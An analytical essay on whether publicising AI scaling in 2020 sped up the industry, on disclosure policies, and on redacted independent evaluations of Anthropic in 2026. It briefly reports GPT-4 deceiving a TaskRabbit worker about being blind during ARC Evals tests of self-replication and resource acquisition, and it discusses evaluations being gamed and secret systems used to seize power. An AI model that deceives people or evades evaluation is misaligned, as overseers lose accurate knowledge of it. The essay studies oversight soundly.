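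Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on 27 July, just after the peak. Investors had also noticed GPT-3 by then. Two days later, Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed the "buzz" around the model in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and noted that OpenAI had only recently opened the API.

The essays reached far fewer people than the demonstrations did. The physicist Michael Nielsen tweeted Branwen's comment about Google's laboratories, and the tweet had 126 likes and 29 retweets when someone mentioned it under Jones's post, *Are we in an AI overhang?* At the peak, people posted 29 messages about GPT-3 every six minutes. Jones's post also reached Hacker News and Slashdot, but Branwen remarked under Slashdot's extract that the informed commenters had left the site long ago.

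Sixteen later posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to Jones's post, and most of them are about AI risk or forecasting. This count covers only those two forums, so it doesn't show who else read the post. An executive who read it would have been unlikely to comment.

### How quickly others caught up

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the fullest account of what other developers did next. By September 2022, Cottier had found 13 models that predict text, use all their parameters on every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute.

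DeepMind's Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020, finishing seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. In October 2020, Branwen wrote that no new model had come near GPT-3. This was true of published models, but DeepMind was about to start training Gopher.

In 2021 he wrote that nobody had built anything much bigger than GPT-3, let alone 100 times bigger, and he still blamed a lack of belief in scaling. He was right about the size, since Gopher had only 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Other developers were catching up with OpenAI without trying to get far ahead of it.

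Google surpassed GPT-3 with PaLM after about 18 months. Meta was the first company to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B after 23 months. The table gives Cottier's estimates of what GPT-3 and OPT-175B required.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trials and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
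| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The $12 million is more than twice the figure Jones used, although Cottier's 90 per cent interval runs from $5 million to $33 million. The total for GPT-3 is about four times the cost of the final run, which supports the reader who told Jones that the real cost would be several times the quoted figure. Even so, money can hardly have been the obstacle for Meta, which could easily have spent as much as OpenAI in 2020 but took two years and then spent $6 million.

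Poorer groups struggled to get enough compute. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that tried to build an open copy of GPT-3, only got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, using chips that a cloud company provided for free. Cottier found that limited access to compute was the main obstacle for most would-be developers, followed by a lack of engineering expertise.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. This is the best evidence for the people who wanted to keep quiet in 2020, because it means that few people at the companies that could afford a much larger model saw the case for building one. Cottier also ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up other developers' work, ahead of donated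 compute and open-source software. But most of that publicity came from people showing what the model could do.

Branwen gave a similar account of the laboratories in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when a reader of Jones's post asked him for an update. He thought that DeepMind had moved towards scaling fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly, and that Facebook's researchers were adopting it reluctantly because they could not get good results otherwise.

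### How much difference GPT-3 made

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. He began by asking how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had been, and used three methods. Extending the average growth in training compute put a model of its size 25 months later. Allowing for the fact that the largest models often run well above the average cut this to two months. And a researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

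0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the figure to six months. The leading companies had been growing more interested in language models since 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise. The three answers are so far apart that the average depends heavily on how they are weighted, and the last step was a matter of judgement.

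Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether such a push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement over the API. Irving credited GPT-3 itself, and the essays were probably a small part of the publicity around it. They would have brought the work forward by about two days if they accounted for 1 per cent of a six-month speed-up, or by about eight weeks if they accounted for 10 per cent of an 18-month speed-up.

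OpenAI could have achieved more by staying silent, because it had the results. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor the GPT-3 paper, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months, again with an interval of one to 18 months.

Defending its plan to release an open model, EleutherAI argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came when the paper appeared, since the only secret was that such a model was possible. Wiener had made the same point about the atomic bomb. The group had an interest in believing this, because it made their own release look harmless. Two of the models it listed to show that others were acquiring the technology, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, had come out before GPT-3. The public ignored the paper until the API demonstrations began, although specialists at rival laboratories would have read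 it sooner.

### ChatGPT and the money

Some large investments came before ChatGPT, and one came before GPT-3. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's progress with language models, and that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. The email, which became public in the American antitrust case against Google, helps explain the investment. It also shows that at least one executive had reached the conclusion that some of Jones's readers were afraid of spreading, and had taken it to his chief executive, a year before those readers discussed it.

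The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Microsoft had quietly invested a further $2 billion in OpenAI since 2019. In October 2022, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about another investment. Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022 that Facebook, Google and DeepMind had already made big investments in AI chips, and he expected training runs costing $10 million to become an ordinary business expense.

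In the same essay, he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which he describes as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. He thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular it would become, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them.

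Branwen calls ChatGPT's launch a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the tech giants. He had asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as one. Press reports and company announcements fit his account. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which news outlets put at $10 billion. In April Google announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind. Branwen says that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger and told DeepMind to focus on a ChatGPT competitor, which became Gemini.

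Chip sales show how far the reaction spread. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. To allow a comparison with 2020, the table uses Nvidia's quarterly reports to show its sales to data centres in the quarter of each event and in the same quarter a year later.

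| Event | Quarter of the event | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, API and essays (May–July 2020) | $1.75 billion | $2.37 billion | 1.4-fold |
| ChatGPT (November 2022–January 2023) | $3.62 billion | $18.40 billion | 5.1-fold |
| GPT-4 (February–April 2023) | $4.28 billion | $22.56 billion | 5.3-fold |

Nvidia's sales grew by about a third in the year after the essays, stayed almost flat through most of 2022, and then quintupled in the year after ChatGPT. These sales include networking equipment and chips for work other than AI, but those can't account for a change of this size. The growth in sales also closely matches the growth in computing power, since the computing power a dollar could buy barely changed from 2023 to the middle of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The timing was partly luck, because Nvidia's H100 went on sale shortly before ChatGPT appeared and gave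 companies a better chip to buy.

The two growth rates also give a rough idea of how much time the surge was worth. If sales of computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023, sixfold growth left them 2.4 times higher than expected. At the slower pace, that extra growth would have taken:

ln 2.4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.96 years

By this measure, the surge put the industry about 11 months ahead. ChatGPT probably also increased the later pace, in which case the true figure is larger. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was six months, and it covered two laboratories rather than the whole chip market.

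GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, too soon to tell from sales which mattered more. Google's alarm and Microsoft's announcement came before GPT-4, so ChatGPT probably started the rush. But OpenAI already had GPT-4, and Branwen thinks it might have convinced people if ChatGPT had not. In that case, the surge would have come a few months later.

Branwen's other late note seems to conflict with this. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would soon talk calmly about models 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics. He thought this unlikely in 2020, but in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". Both notes can be right, because OpenAI developed ChatGPT from the GPT-3 family of models. GPT-3 led to the race through ChatGPT, after more than two years in which other companies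 had seen GPT-3's results and spent comparatively little.

### When people became worried

Readers can use the same dates to judge the essays as warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022 (a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release), and 52 per cent in August 2023.

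Organised warnings about AI and government action on it both came in 2023. In March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November.

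Some government officials had noticed the progress of language models before there was a popular product. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, but by the end of that year, a year before ChatGPT, member states had begun drafting such rules. These officials are more likely to have heard about this progress from companies and academics than from LessWrong.

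Google declared its code red within a month of ChatGPT's release and Microsoft announced its investment within two months, while the executive order took 11. Companies can respond to a popular product faster than governments can, so such a product is a poor substitute for an early warning. The essays came out more than two years before ChatGPT, early enough to help if officials had acted on them.

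The warnings affected some people who were already inclined to listen. One commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* reported that the words "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June 2020, with a link to Branwen's May newsletter. The commenter had come to think that much AI safety research concerned hypothetical systems and would not help with the ones people were building. Others replied with reasons why researchers might not switch to working on real systems, such as the time it takes to learn new skills and the lack of projects ready to join.

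### Influence that leaves no record

An essay that persuaded one founder or funder would not show up in industry totals. The dates allow for such an effect. DeepMind began training Gopher about three months after Jones's post, and Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B suggest that a project of this kind took about that long. Irving's account suggests GPT-3 was the more likely cause, but somebody at DeepMind could still have used one of the essays to argue for more chips. Executives rarely explain in public what persuaded them. Scott's email became public only through a lawsuit, nearly five years after he wrote it, and similar messages from the summer of 2020 may still be private.

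The people most likely to found a company on the scaling hypothesis did not need an essay to persuade them. Several of those who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, including Kaplan and McCandlish, had worked on the scaling laws themselves. Either essay could still have given Anthropic's first investors, who put in $124 million, a short case for investing that much in a new laboratory, though there is no evidence that either did.

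A later example shows that an essay can reach people with money and power. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that continued scaling would soon produce AI more capable than people. It found many readers in Washington and Silicon Valley, and Aschenbrenner then raised an investment fund of more than $1 billion to bet on his forecasts. Unlike Jones in 2020, he had worked at a leading laboratory and was writing for readers whom ChatGPT had already convinced that the subject mattered. Arguments about scaling probably become more persuasive once products support them, but by then more funders have also reached the same conclusion on their own.

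## Ways to warn while withholding details

Jones published his whole argument to everyone at once. Someone with a similar argument could instead show it to a few readers, ask others whether to release it, or publish the conclusion and hold back the evidence. Similarly, computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details once it is fixed. An overhang is harder to handle this way because nobody can patch it, and somebody can act on the argument as long as the money and the chips are there.

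### Asking readers not to spread it

In September 2020, two months after Jones's post, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy posted a draft report on LessWrong about when AI might transform the world. She asked readers not to share it widely in ways that would lose the detail, such as posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. Her reasons were that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view and that the draft might contain errors, not that it might encourage companies to invest.

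A request like this can stop a graph from circulating without its caveats, but it does not control who reads the report. Anyone could open Cotra's draft, including researchers at the companies whose spending it discussed. Jones could have restricted his readership by sending his calculation only to a few officials and safety researchers, but he would then have lost the corrections that strangers offered in the comments. The recipients might also have done nothing, since hardly anyone he knew changed their plans even after GPT-3 came out.

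### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture wrote much stricter rules for its own staff. Its 2022 policy covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and it assigns every project to one of three levels. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with members of named groups, and a public project with anyone.

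The project's leader and a coordinator choose its level of secrecy when it begins. They consider what information the project covers, where that information already exists in writing, who knows it and who should. The coordinator, initially Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every project. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret.

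Making a project less secret is harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. A private project can become public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. The company was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others, as trusted outsiders.

The policy also treats drawing attention to public information as a hazard. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses a published technique for training networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because that would encourage others to try it. If Jones had worked under a rule like this, he would have had trouble publishing his post, even though all his figures were public.

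Conjecture justified its short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. For the same reason, the company preferred staff to share secrets aloud rather than in writing.

This secrecy has drawbacks, as Conjecture acknowledged. Most research ideas are useful mainly because they start other people thinking, which secrecy prevents. The policy also gives the coordinator a great deal of power, including deciding whether a leak was deliberate and therefore punishable by dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret project is dangerous or just commercially valuable. Conjecture published the policy partly so that people could hold the company to account, and it told staff to admit, if asked, that they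 were withholding information. Outsiders therefore know the rules exist, but not whether the company applies them well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who decides alone whether to publish may have misjudged the risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how this gets worse when several people can take the same risky step, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. The step happens if any one person thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody.

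Suppose publishing something would do one unit of harm. Each person who could publish it estimates its value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. The table shows how often somebody publishes if each person acts alone, and how often the group publishes if it votes.

| People able to publish | Each may act alone | The majority decides |
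|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If they have all read the same forum posts, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote will protect them less.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If publication would do one unit of good and each of five people has a veto, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time. Conjecture's rule that every member must agree has this bias, but the company accepted some excess caution because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

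### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Cotra used a survey to check whether one of her own decisions was subject to the unilateralist's curse. She wanted Open Philanthropy to fund research measuring what language models, and systems built from them, could do in the real world. She expected this research to bring superhuman AI closer, since it might reveal commercial uses or help developers improve their models. But like Christiano, she thought the benefits of sharing such information outweighed this. The measurements would help convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to require stronger precautions as models became more capable.

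Cotra sent the survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. The respondents who let Cotra name them included Bostrom, Christiano, Kaplan and Aird, who had all shaped the earlier debate.

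Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked, a majority, would still have been in favour. How Cotra chose the 47 matters more. She tried to include academics, laboratory staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. She also asked respondents to suggest anyone she had missed, but nobody did.

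One commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and had picked the recipients herself. She began her email by saying she wanted to launch the programme, and the replies were not anonymous. A researcher who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy therefore had a reason to reply favourably. The commenter took no position on the programme itself.

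Some respondents also had doubts that a vote could not settle. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive but thought it would be bad if the programme paid for something like a $5 million training run for language models in game environments. He was more comfortable with projects costing less than $1 million. Nate Soares of MIRI answered that he had no idea. He thought tests of AI capabilities had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous ability. He would rather have put the effort into setting hard limits on capabilities straight away.

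Soares's objection applies to any warning, including Jones's, because a warning's benefit depends on somebody having a useful response ready. A survey can correct one person's misjudgement of the risks, but it cannot provide that response.

Asking people for advice about information also reveals it to them. This did not matter to Cotra, who was going to announce the programme anyway. But if 47 people were told a real secret and each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that none of them leaked it would be only 62 per cent. Wide consultation therefore works best for information that is not very secret, such as Jones's.

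### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

Testers who learn something sensitive about a model can publish their conclusion and leave out how they reached it. In March 2023, ARC Evals published a short account of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had checked whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money and computing power without help, and concluded that they could not. It outlined the tests and gave a few examples.

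In one famous example, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. Many people who repeated the story did not know that a researcher had operated the website for the model. When testers leave out their methods, readers have to guess how much the model did by itself, and a striking anecdote encourages them to overestimate it.

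ARC Evals became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023. By 2026 it had far more access to information inside companies, though the terms varied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a risk report Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Anthropic had relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

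Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but a veto makes the absence of a published review hard to interpret, because the public might never learn that a critical one had existed.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and tell the public their conclusions. They were not supposed to hold shares in the company they were evaluating.

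METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

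This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare METR's estimate of how fast models are improving with public test scores. But they have to trust METR on the more alarming claim, that AI is speeding up its own development, because test scores do not show why models are improving.

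Conclusions drawn from hidden evidence are harder to trust when that evidence is unclear. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another group might have reached a different estimate from the same material. Outsiders had faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed that model's rapid gains to human researchers rather than AI, but it acknowledged that it could not publish the supporting details.

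Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

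The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have thought it meant the company was well short of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models is low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

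An evaluator may also miss things. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Evaluators with deep access can also become targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information in either case.

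### Who gains from the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of Jones's readers had the same concern in 2020, but Anthropic would also benefit from keeping the information to itself. For anyone worried about a race, a method that doubles the speed of research is dangerous in a competitor's hands. It is also a valuable trade secret, which Anthropic would have good reason to hide even if it did not care about safety.

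By Wiener's reasoning about the atomic bomb, the published conclusion was itself a hint to competitors. They could learn from it that AI could speed up a leading laboratory's research a good deal, although those already using AI this way would have had their own evidence. The redactions could still keep the method from them. Knowing the method might save a competitor months of work, and if so, Anthropic was right that publishing the evidence would speed others up. But outsiders can't judge how large that effect would be without seeing the redacted material.

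The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked to see the redacted information. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

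The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a reply also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He also pointed out that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence.

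Byrne has a good point. Competitors would benefit only if the committee leaked the report, and Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk with METR. By Conjecture's arithmetic, each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and politicians may be worse at keeping technical secrets than professional evaluators. But a committee that answers to voters can ask questions an evaluator might not, such as whether the company should continue at all. A small, secure reading room would reduce the risk of a leak without leaving the decision entirely to the company.

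### The dispute over secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about advanced AI was harmful because it would intensify the race. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He now thought that competitors would race about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a milestone, and that secrecy would mainly keep the public uninformed. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

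Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. GPT-4's delay of about seven months fits this range. He expected the delay to grow as companies began using their best models for research. A few dozen people might then have to decide whether a system more capable than any human was safe. They could make a mistake that outsiders would have caught, or use the system to seize power.

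Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their models' weights (the trained parameters) secure but disclose what the models could do. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would publish its best internal results. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally, publish its argument that those models were safe, and let employees criticise that argument without prior approval. Kokotajlo thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. He accepted that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thought companies and governments would exaggerate this drawback.

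One commenter thought the measures would speed up other developers a great deal. They could use published results to choose the right research and raise money, and they could train their own models on the outputs of models they were given access to. The commenter also worried that openness might help the wrong companies. If the most careful developers also keep the best secrets, they would lose more than reckless ones if everyone were forced to disclose.

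Another participant replied that this explained why a company would not want to be the only one to disclose information, but that a rule binding every company had to be judged by its overall effect. A larger lead over competitors makes secrecy safer only if the leading company uses that lead to take precautions. The participant also thought that people in the industry and investors probably already knew roughly what was happening. The public did not, and without a credible source they could easily dismiss what they heard as hype.

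In 2020, few people even at DeepMind and Google saw how useful larger models would be. By 2025, the companies hardly needed anyone to tell them that scaling worked, so a general statement about capabilities was less likely to create a new competitor. A specific technique could still help an existing one. That supports publishing results and withholding methods, as METR did, as long as someone other than the developer can check what was withheld.

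The response to METR's assessment also somewhat supports the idea that people need a credible source. The parliamentary committee first wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, about three weeks after METR published its conclusions with most of the best evidence removed. Jones had shown all his working in 2020, and there is no sign that any legislature took up his argument. Politicians were paying far more attention to AI by 2026, so the comparison makes METR's approach look more effective than it was, but the committee did not need to see the methods to know what to ask for.
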